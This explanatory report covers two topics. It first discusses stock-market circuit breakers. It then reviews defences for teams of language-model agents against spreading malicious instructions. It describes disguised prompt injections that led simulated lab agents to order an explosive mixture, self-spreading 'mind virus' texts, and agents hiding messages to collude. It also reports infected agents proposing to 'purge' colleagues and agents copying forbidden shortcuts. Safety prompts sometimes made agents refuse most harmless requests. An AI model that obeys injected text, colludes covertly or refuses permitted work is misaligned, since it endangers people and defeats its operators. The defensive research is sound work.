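Other studies found a magnet effect in prices themselves. *The impacts of circuit breakers on China's stock market* (Li, Hou and Zhang, 2021) found one in falling prices, for both the index and individual shares. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) also found one, and reported that it interacted with the daily limits on single shares. A few shares hit their upper limit while the rest of the market was collapsing. On one measure, the pull of that limit was six times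 as strong when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt. Two defences with similar aims may therefore have strengthened each other's side effects. All these studies rely on the same two days of halts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had studied different events.

### Pauses in single securities in August 2015

On 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after falls around the world. The S&P 500 did not fall far enough to trigger the market-wide rule, but a separate rule pauses trading in a single security for five minutes when its price leaves a permitted band. More than 1,200 of these pauses occurred that morning, according to *ETFs* (2016) by WisdomTree, a company that sells exchange-traded funds.

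An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of assets, often shares, and trades like a share. Dealers normally keep its price close to the value of the basket. When the fund is cheaper than the basket, they buy the fund and sell the shares it holds. If some of those shares are not trading, dealers can't be sure what the basket is worth and can't sell all of it. They are then likely to offer less for the fund or stop bidding, which may push its price outside its own band and cause another pause.

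The pattern of pauses fits this explanation. In Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cites an estimate that exchange-traded funds accounted for more than 1,000 of the pauses, or about 85%. The SEC's chair said some funds seemed to have traded far below the value of their assets. These figures do not show how many pauses resulted from earlier ones, and some funds might have fallen sharply anyway. Pauses also occurred as prices recovered, when they could only delay the return to normal.

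Some exchanges later began extending a fund's reopening auction if it produced a price outside a set range, to give more buyers and sellers time to arrive. The Working Group found that in March 2020 funds on these exchanges were less likely to be paused again soon after reopening than funds on an exchange without such extensions.

### The American halts of March 2020

As Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold for halting trade on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. On 16 March it did so within one second of trading. The index fell further after every halt, but its daily loss never reached 13%.

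The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, and found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. Price quotes became steadier after trading resumed, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group also argued that neither threshold had drawn the index towards it, because the index kept falling after the halts and then stopped short of 13%. But the continued fall doesn't rule out a magnet effect at 7%, because traders could have hurried to sell before the halt and then found further reasons to sell after it. Many of the group's members ran or used the system they were judging.

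Three of the four halts came in the first six minutes of the day, after index futures had already fallen by their overnight limit of 5%, so traders had little time to react to the threshold. The halt of 18 March is a better test, because the index slid for about two hours before its loss reached 7% at 12:56 p.m. Just before that halt, the number of shares on offer at the best available prices was close to January's level for most groups of securities. This is only partly reassuring, because Jian and colleagues had found in China that the supply of such offers barely changed near the threshold while the demand for immediate trades rose.

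Research by the exchanges' trade association, the World Federation of Exchanges, supports the Working Group. Its *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* reports that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rush to sell, and that prices were steadier afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* is less favourable about the first moments after reopening, when volatility rose and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. It also reports more trading overall and more buying of the shares that had fallen most.

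In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied nine halts in six countries that month. Prices moved faster as they approached the limit, as the magnet effect predicts, but in most cases trading volume fell, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to sell. Prices can also fall quickly when few people are willing to buy, so measuring only the speed of the fall cannot distinguish a rush to sell from a shortage of buyers.

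Even if the halts did no harm, they may not have been needed. Hui Chen, who worked on the model, told Vereckey that there had been "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

### Where to set the thresholds and how long to halt

China's thresholds were close to those the United States had already tried and abandoned. In October 1997 a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index stopped American trading for 30 minutes, and a 550-point fall closed the market for the day. The table compares that episode with the later ones.

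| Day | First halt | Next threshold | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1997, US | 4.5% fall, 30 minutes | About 7%, closed for the day | Reached in 24 minutes |
| 4 January 2016, China | 5% fall, 15 minutes | 7%, closed for the day | Reached in about 6 minutes |
| 7 January 2016, China | 5% fall, 15 minutes | 7%, closed for the day | Reached in about 1 minute |
| 9 March 2020, US | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | Lowest point −8.0% |
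| 12 March 2020, US | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | Lowest point −9.6% |
| 16 March 2020, US | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | Lowest point −12.2% |
| 18 March 2020, US | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | Lowest point −9.8% |

The market reached the second threshold on all three days when that threshold was less than three percentage points beyond the first, but never when the gap was six points. This is partly because a falling market is more likely to drop another two points than another six. But the gap also affects how traders behave. When trading resumed in China, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that another small fall would prevent them from selling until the next morning. The Working Group says that setting the thresholds low and close together, and closing the market for the day at the second, may have added to the selling in 1997.

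The American thresholds of 1997 had also become stricter as the index rose, because they were set in points. The 350-point threshold equalled a fall of about 5.4% when the exchanges proposed it, but only 4.5% by October, a fall that had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the thresholds at 10%, 20% and 30%, which proved too wide for some crises. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt, and the exchanges then agreed on the present levels.

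A sensible threshold depends on how much prices normally move. If daily changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, an index would almost never be down 5% at any point in the day. With a standard deviation of 2%, it would happen on about one day in 80. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve would produce, but for the same reason a threshold that suits one country can be far too tight for another. Chen recommends wider thresholds for China than for the United States because China's market is more volatile.

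The length of the closure probably matters as well. In the model, a closure with three-quarters of the day left makes the price up to 1.2% lower than it would have been without a circuit breaker. With a quarter of the day left, the difference is at most 0.3%. Investors who expect a shorter closure have less reason to sell beforehand. This may help explain why the evidence against halts is stronger in China, where the second halt lasted for the rest of the day. The 20% threshold in the United States would also close the market for the day, but the index has never reached it under the present rule, and the Working Group drew no conclusion about a magnet effect there.

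But a very short halt may leave too little time to find buyers. The first American halts lasted one or two hours, and the exchanges shortened them as computers got better at handling large numbers of orders. After March 2020 the Working Group kept the halt at 15 minutes, but index futures now resume trading five minutes before shares do, so that investors can see a market price before they have to decide whether to trade shares.

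Regulators could also base halts on something other than the size of the fall. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* found, in another mathematical model, that a halt triggered by high volatility weakens the magnet effect. Chen suggests that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. Traders would find halts under such a rule harder to anticipate, but uncertainty about when they will be able to trade could itself make some of them sell early.

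## Making language-model agents suspicious of harmful messages

Language-model agents that work as a team instruct one another in ordinary language, so an attacker who misleads one agent may reach the others through it. One defence is to make every agent more suspicious of the messages it receives. In a simulated laboratory in 2025, this reduced the number of successful attacks, but some of the suspicious agents also refused most of the unusual but harmless requests they received. General warnings greatly reduced cooperation, while giving agents false memories of having refused a harmful order hardly affected it.

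### How an instruction spreads between agents

A language model receives its operator's rules, its user's request, a teammate's message and the contents of a web page all as text. It may therefore follow an instruction in text that it should only have read. If the text also includes an instruction to tell the rest of the team, and the agent complies, the next agent receives the message from a teammate rather than from the original outside source.

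Software can copy a harmful message from one agent to others. For example, several agents may share a memory that stores incoming text and images unchanged, and the others later read whatever one agent saves there. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) study a different route, in which an agent adopts an idea or goal and persuades others to adopt it too. They call such ideas mind viruses and describe an agent that has adopted one as infected.

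Suppose each infected agent meets n others and infects each of them with probability p. It then infects np others on average, so the idea spreads if np is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In one set of tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that had copied the idea into their own standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings. At that rate, the idea would spread if each infected agent met at least two others. Agents that had saved it in an ordinary file passed it on in only 17% of meetings, mostly because they overlooked or ignored the file's contents when they next started work. Each of them would have to meet about six others for the idea to spread.

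A defence can therefore stop an outbreak without blocking every message. But in a small team, an attacker may need to reach only one agent that controls dangerous equipment, and an outbreak can reach that agent even if it would soon die out.

The first agent can also go wrong without an attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent may occasionally try a forbidden shortcut, such as looking up restricted answers, which other agents then adopt. The harm grows if agents adopt the shortcut faster than they correct themselves. As a possible example, the paper cites an investigation that counted roughly 1,200 participants on an unauthorised message board for OpenAI agents. About 700 agents took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody has publicly established how the agents found the board,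 so the incident does not prove that the strategy passed from one agent to another.

### A laboratory with one compromised agent

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They modelled it on an earlier AI-assisted laboratory and replaced its human supervisor with an agent called Atlas, which assigned the work. The other six searched the literature, planned experiments, operated a robot, designed equipment, advised on reactions and safety, and analysed data. Every agent could message the others and run code.

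Each run began with a legitimate task, improving a porous crystalline material. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of five agents, chosen at random. They never sent it to Atlas, which had authority over the others, or to Deng, the robot technician, which would probably have carried it out without spreading it. The instruction asked for a mixture of chemicals that would explode. The researchers wrote 12 versions, disguised as emergencies, clients' orders, maintenance work and so on. All of them told the agent to inform its colleagues.

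A run ended when an agent ordered the robot to make the mixture, the agents stopped sending messages, or they reached a message limit. The researchers defined robustness as the share of runs without an explosion.

In one run without a defence, Faraday, the agent that advised on safety, told its colleague Curie that an important client urgently needed a chemical blend. Curie suspended the real project and informed Atlas, the laboratory's manager. Atlas told Deng to get the robot ready, and Deng ran the code that caused the explosion. Each agent reworded the request, so a filter that looked for copies of the original text could have missed the later messages.

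Peigné and colleagues tested two kinds of defence, each in a passive and an active version, and applied each one to all seven agents. The first kind was a safety instruction added to the system prompt, the text a model receives before anything else. The passive version told agents to look out for attempts to get around their rules and to respond as usual. The active version also told them to warn their colleagues.

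The second kind of defence was a false memory, which the researchers call a vaccine. Each agent's earliest memories were invented incidents in which it refused a harmful order. In one passive memory, the agent ignored an order to flood the laboratory. In an active one, it refused to send the microscopes to an outside address and warned a colleague of a possible security breach. None of the defences mentioned explosions, so the agents had to apply the lesson to a new kind of attack.

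The researchers ran 36 simulations for each combination of defence and model, using five OpenAI models, for a total of 900 runs. Without a defence, 76.7% of runs ended without an explosion. This rose to 87.2% with passive instructions, 87.8% with active instructions, 83.3% with passive memories, and 90.0% with active memories.

The last figure means that explosions fell from 42 in 180 runs to 18, which is too large a drop to be due to chance. The ranking of the four defences is much less certain. Active memories led to 18 explosions and active instructions to 22, which is too small a difference to rank one above the other, and even the fall from 42 to 30 with passive memories could be due to chance.

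Results also varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini was the weakest without a defence, causing an explosion in half its runs. Passive memories did not improve its robustness, but active ones raised it to 86.1%. GPT-4 Turbo and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o caused no explosions with either kind of instruction.

GPT-3.5 Turbo caused 5 explosions in 36 runs without a defence, 10 with passive instructions and 12 with active ones. The instructions may have backfired for this model, but the samples are small, and with 20 comparisons between a defended model and an undefended one, one or two are likely to look bad by chance. The researchers did not investigate why the model did worse with instructions. One possibility is that telling a weak model to be alert to threats makes it take a fake emergency more seriously.

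### The cost in cooperation

To measure cooperation, Peigné and colleagues took 30 agents from runs without a defence, each with a history of seven messages. They gave each agent one of the defences or none and sent it one of six unusual but harmless requests. One request was to study how pesticide residues in farm runoff damage the nervous system. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had done as asked. The table shows how often agents accepted.

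| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive memories | Active memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.7% | 80.0% | 87.8% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.4% | 29.4% | 42.8% | 63.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 97.8% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 91.7% | 26.1% | 16.7% | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.2% | 63.9% | 77.8% | 91.1% | 90.6% |
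| Published average | 87.1% | 52.3% | 60.7% | 87.5% | 87.6% |

The researchers report 5,400 trials, but the combinations they describe add up to only 4,500. The published averages also differ by up to 1.2 points from the averages of the table's five rows. A sixth model left out of the table would explain both, though this is a guess. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main result.

The researchers conclude that there is a "potential trade-off" between security and cooperation. Their figures support this for instructions, which reduced acceptance of harmless requests by 26 to 35 percentage points on average, but not for false memories. Active memories had the highest average robustness and caused no measurable loss of cooperation. The contrast is clearest in the August version of GPT-4o. Passive instructions, active instructions and passive memories all prevented every explosion, but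 the model accepted 26% of the harmless requests with passive instructions, 17% with active instructions and 92% with passive memories. Instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo both less robust and less cooperative.

The side effects therefore seem to come from the form of the defence rather than from resistance to attack itself. Perhaps a general warning makes an agent doubt anything unusual, while an example shows it what a harmful instruction looks like. Nobody has tested this explanation on these agents.

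The measure of cooperation is also narrow. All six requests concerned poisons, pollution or radiation, so some refusals may reflect a model's usual caution about dangerous subjects. GPT-4 Turbo refused more than a third of them even with no defence. Agents might accept everyday requests from teammates much more often, whatever the defence.

More importantly, the researchers tested agents one at a time, so no other agent could explain a request after a refusal, reassign the job or fall behind while waiting for the result. The test therefore measures something close to the immediate effect, and the loss to the whole team could be smaller or larger.

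The effect could be larger when a job passes through several agents. If each of four agents accepts its part with probability c, the team finishes the job with probability c⁴. With the average acceptance rates in the table, that is about 58% without a defence, 59% with active memories and 7% with passive instructions. This assumes that nobody asks twice and that the agents decide independently.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Let s be the share of unusual requests that are malicious, H the harm from a successful attack and c the cost of refusing a harmless request. A defence that prevents a fraction g of attacks from succeeding and causes agents to refuse an extra fraction f of harmless requests is worth having if

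s × g × H > (1 − s) × f × c.

For passive instructions, g is about 0.105 and f about 0.348. If one unusual request in 100 is malicious, the defence is worthwhile only when a successful attack does at least 330 times as much harm as a refusal. A laboratory explosion surely does, but a spoiled draft report may not, in which case the operator might do better without that defence. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate experiments.

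Suspicion can also improve a team's work. Wu and colleagues describe research by Huang and colleagues, who found that teams could cope better with faulty members when agents challenged one another's output or when an inspector reviewed their messages. The acceptance rates in the table do not separate a habit of checking a colleague's work from a habit of refusing it. The laboratory results suggest that some defences risk the breakdown of cooperation that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warned about, but that this breakdown can be avoided.

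### What newer models do

All five models in the laboratory are now more than two years old. Findings on newer models conflict about how easily harmful instructions spread, partly because the studies tested different kinds of contact between agents.

Papadopoulos and colleagues used two set-ups. In the first, six agents worked on a software project, and one of them tried to persuade the others of an idea, such as protecting whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. In the second, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot everything about the meeting except what they had written in their files. The researchers used another language model to rewrite the infectious texts over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best.

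Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and newer, more capable models tended to resist them better. In the software team, the idea of AI supremacy infected agents running on Gemini 3 Flash but not those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable models were not always more resistant, though. In the paired meetings, where the texts asked agents to carry out an action, GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the text in its standing instructions, it deleted it and warned the other agent.

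A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped these action texts almost completely. The researchers then tried to defeat the warning by evolving new texts against it, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, no text had spread beyond the first agent it reached, and most had not persuaded even that one. In many meetings the warned agent also "cured" the infected one by convincing it to remove the text from its own instructions. This helpful response effect protected some agents that had not received the warning.

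*Cowpox*, a defence for agents that process images as well as text, deliberately uses the same idea. It distributes a "cure sample" among the agents so that they become immune before the attack reaches them.

These results are more encouraging than those from the laboratory, but the warning was also more specific. It told agents not to comply with ideas that came with a request to pass them on, whereas the laboratory's instructions described attacks only in general terms. The warning worked because every successful text the researchers had evolved contained an open request to spread it. It may be less useful against influence without such a request, as in a study by Weckbecker and colleagues where apparently harmless conversations shifted other agents' preferences for certain animals.

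The warning may also make agents refuse legitimate requests, because teamwork often involves asking someone to do something and tell the others. For example, a manager might write "use the new file format and let everyone know." The tests of the warning measured infection, so they do not show how often a warned agent would refuse such a message.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that infections spread much more easily among agents that read one another's shared material. Agents that read an infected item adopted its instructions 69% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna, 76% for Kimi K2.6, 94% for GPT-OSS-120B and 100% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each agent infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. The main limit on spread was how often agents came across infected items, and the number of infected agents grew by only about one every two time steps.

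The two studies are compatible if agents trust material in a shared workspace more than messages from a stranger. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents became harder to infect when the researchers presented the contact as social media. In a copy of a social network for AI agents, the researchers' usual methods produced no text that kept spreading, partly because unrelated posts diluted the message.

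Work that an agent inherits may be even riskier. Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios in which an agent took over an unfinished task. On normal tasks, the agents did something harmful in 0% to 5% of cases. When the earlier work contained an unsafe plan and its next harmful step, the agents carried it out in 40% to 95% of cases. That was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when the researchers directly asked for the same harmful result. A defence that makes agents suspicious of requests may therefore protect them less well against unfinished work, because nobody appears to be making a request.

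The researchers wrote the unsafe plans with a modified model and placed them in the agents' records, so the result shows how agents behave after exposure, not how often exposure happens. They recommend training agents to notice and abandon unsafe plans, and closing the routes through which one agent's work can unintentionally reach another. These measures could reduce infection without making agents distrust every other agent. The 17% figure for ordinary files suggests that preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions could also help, because infectious text would have to survive in files that agents often ignore. However, the agents that chose to use those files may already have been less convinced.

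### Rewording every message

Suspicion offers little protection when a harmful message looks ordinary. The rewording experiment on ChatDev, the team of software-writing agents described at the start, tested a defence against messages hidden in ordinary text. The full results from Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also include partial successes.

| Result in 50 attempts | No rewording | Simple rewording | Rewording that considers context |
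|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Partial success | 19 | 16 | 14 |
| Failure | 16 | 30 | 33 |

The damage varied considerably between the five programs. The agents fully succeeded at a drawing program in 7 of 10 attempts without rewording, never with simple rewording, and once with the other kind. They never fully succeeded at a poker game, but both kinds of rewording raised outright failures from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. Attempts at a maze generator failed about as often with rewording as without. Rewording may do the most harm when agents have to agree on exact names and details, but the experiment did not test this.

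Some hidden channels survived because rewording changes a message's phrasing but must keep most of its meaning for the agents to work together. Colluding agents can still hide information in some of the meaning that is kept. A more drastic rewrite would presumably remove more of the hidden content, but also more of the useful content.

Other ways of altering messages interfere less with agents' work. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a system by Abdelnabi and colleagues that protects travel-planning assistants from dishonest outside agents. It converts incoming requests into a fixed format, withholds personal information that the task does not require and checks each action the assistant proposes. Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2%, and attacks that deleted calendar entries fell from 45% to zero, while the assistants could still complete complicated plans. This system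 has a different aim from defences that look for secret codes between teammates. It also benefits from a task with a predictable vocabulary, because a designer can list in advance what a travel assistant needs to say about flights and hotels, but cannot do the same for a team of programmers.

### Lost performance and harmful group behaviour

A team's performance falls when its members refuse or misunderstand requests and finish less work. This is different from a new harmful group behaviour, which the defence triggers and which arises from the way agents react to one another. For example, agents might keep warning one another about a harmless message until none of them is doing the original task.

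In the rewording experiment, the agents wrote worse software because a program had altered their messages, and the results give no sign that they developed a new way of behaving as a group. In the cooperation test, single agents became less willing to cooperate, which would probably reduce a team's performance, though the researchers did not measure this. Each agent faced its request alone, so no group behaviour could appear.

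The laboratory runs could in principle have revealed a harmful effect on the group, because all seven agents reacted to one another. The clearest change the researchers report was helpful. In one run with active memories, an agent called Edison accepted the malicious instruction and sent it to Atlas. Atlas did not comply, and asked Bohr, the literature specialist, to report anything unusual. Bohr then sent a similar warning to Edison, apparently without knowing that Edison was the source. The extra explosions with GPT-3.5 Turbo are the only hint of a harmful effect on the group, and they could equally have come from individual agents that misjudged the message.

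A false alarm could spread the same way a malicious instruction does. If each warned agent warns n others and each of those repeats the warning with probability p, the alarm grows when np is above 1. An attacker could disrupt the team with a message that merely looks suspicious. Peigné and colleagues attacked the laboratory in every run that had a defence, so their results don't measure how often active memories would cause such alarms in normal work.

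Agents that resist harmful messages may also provoke compromised agents to act against them. Three of the 12 malicious instructions told compromised agents to work together against any colleague that refused, by persuading it or making sure it could not interfere. In the software team studied by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents infected with harmful ideas often discussed converting or "purging" the others, and one proposed to "functionally isolate" a colleague that had not replied. Those agents had received no warning, so no defence had caused this behaviour. But an operator who protects only some members of a team could expose them to the same treatment, and lose the agents best able to stop the attack.

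## Isolating and blocking language-model agents

A defender can cut a suspected agent's links to the other agents instead of warning them about it. In tests with simulated attackers, this usually stopped wrong answers from spreading. But when compromised agents are rare, even an accurate detector mostly isolates harmless ones, and how much harm this does depends on how the agents are connected. Blocking can also do harm when the blocked agent or tool was a safeguard, because the other agents may finish the task without it.

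### How G-Safeguard cuts off an agent

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for groups of agents that discuss a problem over several rounds. After each round, the system represents the conversation as a graph in which each agent is a node and each link stands for the messages one agent has sent another. A program converts everything each agent has written, and the messages on each link, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

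A graph neural network, a program that learns patterns in networks, then estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. It combines an agent's numbers with those of the agents that send it messages and repeats this several times, so the estimate also reflects agents further away. The researchers trained it on conversations in which the attackers were known. Before the next round, G-Safeguard removes the outgoing links of every agent it classifies as risky. These agents can still read messages, but other agents don't receive their replies.

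The researchers tested the system on groups of agents arranged as chains, trees, stars and random networks. In one kind of attack, some agents argued for a wrong answer to a quiz question. In the others, the attacking agents passed on instructions hidden in a tool's output, or conclusions based on false information in their memory. The researchers mainly measured the share of agents that gave a wrong or malicious answer. The table shows the results for common-sense questions in a star network.

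| | Before discussion | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no defence | 29% | 39% | 47% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini, G-Safeguard | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no defence | 25% | 48% | 66% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3, G-Safeguard | 25% | 29% | 30% | 29% |

G-Safeguard stopped most of the spread but did not reduce the share of wrong answers below its starting level. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. They trained it on groups of eight agents, and it also worked in larger ones. In a group of 65, 12% of answers were bad after three rounds with the defence, compared with 51% without it.

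Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception. Under tool attacks, a larger share of its agents behaved badly with G-Safeguard than without it in all four layouts. In the star network, the share was 25% with G-Safeguard and 17% without it. The percentages suggest about 120 agents per layout, in groups whose members influenced one another, so chance could explain any one of these increases. Increases in all four layouts look more like a real harmful effect of the defence, but the researchers do not discuss a cause.

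### Repairing agents instead of removing them

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to undo the damage caused by harmful content as well as stop it. It gives each agent a separate node for every round, so that the system can trace when harmful content arrived and where it went next. A quick scoring program picks the three most suspicious nodes. A small language model then follows the links around them, reading messages, memories and tool outputs, and a second model decides which nodes are harmful and what made them so.

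PropGuard repairs the earliest harmful nodes it finds. Depending on the cause, it suppresses a malicious instruction, cleans a poisoned memory, or reruns a tool or agent. It then replays all later steps that depended on the repaired nodes. The table shows the share of tasks that each defence protected in a random network of GPT-4o mini agents.

| | Malicious prompts | Tool attacks | Memory attacks |
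|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.0% | 51.7% | 53.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 75.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| PropGuard, cutting links instead of repairing | 76.7% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| PropGuard | 83.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |

The last two rows give the best evidence that isolation itself does harm, because both versions find suspects in the same way. If each column covers 60 tasks, as the percentages suggest, repair saved four, six and five more tasks than cutting links did. These differences are small, but all three favour repair, which also left fewer agents misled.

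Yan and colleagues also tested an older defence, AgentXposed, in a version that removes suspected agents. On mathematics problems, it lowered the success rate in every layout, from between 72% and 77% without a defence to between 57% and 65% with it. Removing agents may not be the cause, because two other defences, which question agents or correct their messages without removing any, did about as badly on the same problems.

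### Sending tasks around weakened agents

An agent can also become unreliable without an attacker, for example when its memory goes out of date. In *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), these agents keep responding normally but solve problems less well. Neighbouring agents review every piece of work before anyone uses it. If the reviewer's score is low or its repeated scores disagree, two agents review the work together and, if they still reject it, write a replacement.

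MeshHeal also uses the review scores to keep a record of each agent. It compares an agent with healthy neighbours that do the same kind of work, allowing for how much those neighbours normally vary. An agent that falls somewhat behind goes on a watch list, and its work then always gets the stricter review. If it falls far behind in two consecutive updates, the system isolates it and sends its tasks to other agents with the same ability. About every ten tasks, an isolated agent can get a trial task, and good results allow it to return.

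In the main test, the researchers replaced the model behind two of six agents with a much weaker one. The system answered 83.1% of questions correctly before the change and 83.9% after. In a longer test, MeshHeal took 8 tasks on average to isolate one weakened agent and 12 to isolate the other. After the researchers restored the original models, the agents needed about 45 tasks to return to normal work.

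MeshHeal isolates agents less completely than G-Safeguard does, because isolated agents still pass on other agents' messages. This keeps the network connected and is reasonable if an agent has only become less capable, but a malicious agent might alter the messages it passes on. The tasks in the test arrived one at a time, so the test could not show whether the remaining agents would become overloaded, as the five servers did.

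### Attack success and completed work

These studies differ in how much of the system they measured. Wang and colleagues mostly counted agents that gave bad answers, but on two sets of questions they also took a majority vote among the agents, which comes closer to measuring the whole system's performance. Without G-Safeguard, groups of DeepSeek-V3 or Llama agents in highly connected networks answered fewer than half of the common-sense questions correctly.

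| Defence | Measure of attack or failure | Measure of the whole system | Measure of wrongly suspected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Share of agents with bad answers | Majority vote, two question sets | Overall accuracy of the detector |
| PropGuard | Share of agents with bad answers | Share of tasks protected | Accuracy in finding the source |
| MeshHeal | Time to isolate weakened agents | Share of correct final answers | Healthy agents isolated |
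| DART | Time to isolate attackers | Task success before, during and after the attack | Share of harmless agents isolated |

The last row covers a reputation system. *DART* (2026) describes a test with 19 honest agents and three malicious ones, two of which behaved honestly 30% or 40% of the time. Its measures are the broadest because they let a defender compare the work done after isolation with the work done before the attack, and see how many harmless agents the system lost in the process.

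Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for a count of false positives. If 2 of 100 agents are compromised, a detector that never flags an agent is 98% accurate. The attackers in Wang and colleagues' tests followed fixed instructions and did not change tactics when they lost their links, so the results show how the other agents responded to the defence but not how an attacker might adapt to it.

### When most of the isolated agents are harmless

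Suppose 2 agents in a group of 100 are compromised. A detector catches 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On average it isolates 1.9 compromised agents and 4.9 harmless ones, about 7 in all, of which 72% are harmless. If q is the share of agents that are compromised, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the harmless share of isolated agents is

f(1 − q) / [f(1 − q) + dq].

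The table keeps the detection rate at 95%.

| Compromised agents in 100 | False-positive rate | Compromised agents isolated | Harmless agents isolated | Harmless share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1.9 | 4.9 | 72% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 4 | 17% |
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 5 | 100% |

The first and fourth rows use the same detector, which looks much better when attackers are common, as they usually are in experiments. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, three of eight agents were attackers. At that rate, only 8% of isolated agents would be harmless. An operator who relied on such a test would badly underestimate that share in a system where attacks are rare.

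Small tests can also miss false positives. MeshHeal isolated none of the four healthy agents with either of two pairs of models. If each healthy agent had a 5% chance of wrongful isolation in each test, both tests would still isolate none of them about two times in three. The comparison with a simpler rule, which isolated agents below a fixed score, is more informative. That rule isolated all four healthy agents with one pair of models and none with the other, so a threshold that works for one model may fail badly for another.

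A detection rate of 95% is probably too high. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested methods for identifying which agent caused a group to fail, and the best one named the right agent a little more than half the time on average. Spotting an attacker during a conversation is a different task, but the result suggests that assigning blame is hard. If the detection rate fell to 50% and the false-positive rate stayed at 5%, 83% of isolated agents would be harmless.

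If isolation is permanent, repeated checks isolate more harmless agents. If errors were independent, a harmless agent would have a 40% chance of being isolated within ten rounds. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because an agent with an unusual style may look suspicious every time while others never do.

A defender can require two suspicious readings before isolating an agent, much as MeshHeal does. If errors are independent, this would reduce the share of isolated agents that are harmless in the first row from 72% to 12%, and the detector would still catch 90% of compromised agents. But waiting for a second reading gives the attacker another round to spread its message. Among the DeepSeek-V3 agents in the star network, one round without a defence raised the share of bad answers from 25% to 48%.

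Mistakes do less harm when the defender repairs suspect agents instead of isolating them. In one memory attack that Yan and colleagues describe, the scoring program ranked misled honest agents above the real attackers. PropGuard then found all the attackers but also listed one harmless agent as a source. It reran that agent, and the group still reached the right answer.

Asking a suspected agent to correct its own work is riskier. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, falsely accused agents of mistakes after the agents had finished a task correctly. The agents could not check the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Across 14 recent models, the agents damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs. Stronger models often did so even after finding evidence that supported their original work.

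### Chains, stars and fully connected networks

The effects of the same seven isolations vary greatly between networks. In a chain, where each agent hands its work to the next, isolating one agent stops the work of all earlier agents from reaching the end. If 98 of 100 agents are harmless and each has a 95% chance of not being flagged, the chance that the detector isolates none of them is 0.95⁹⁸, or less than 1%. Seven cuts at random points would split the chain into eight pieces averaging 12 or 13 agents each.

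Isolating or blocking an agent would stop a production line, in which each agent does one step. It would matter less in the quiz experiments, where every agent answered the same question and the remaining agents could still vote.

In a star network, all messages pass through one central agent. If the detector isolates seven of the outer agents, the group loses their work but the others can continue. If it isolates the central agent, nobody can communicate. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector isolates a harmless central agent in one check out of 20. MeshHeal shows how much a group can depend on such an agent by comparing its own system with one built on AutoGen, in which every task went through a manager. Weakening the manager and one other agent reduced the AutoGen system's accuracy from 79% to 42%. The manager was weakened rather than isolated, but in both cases the rest of the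 group cannot work around it.

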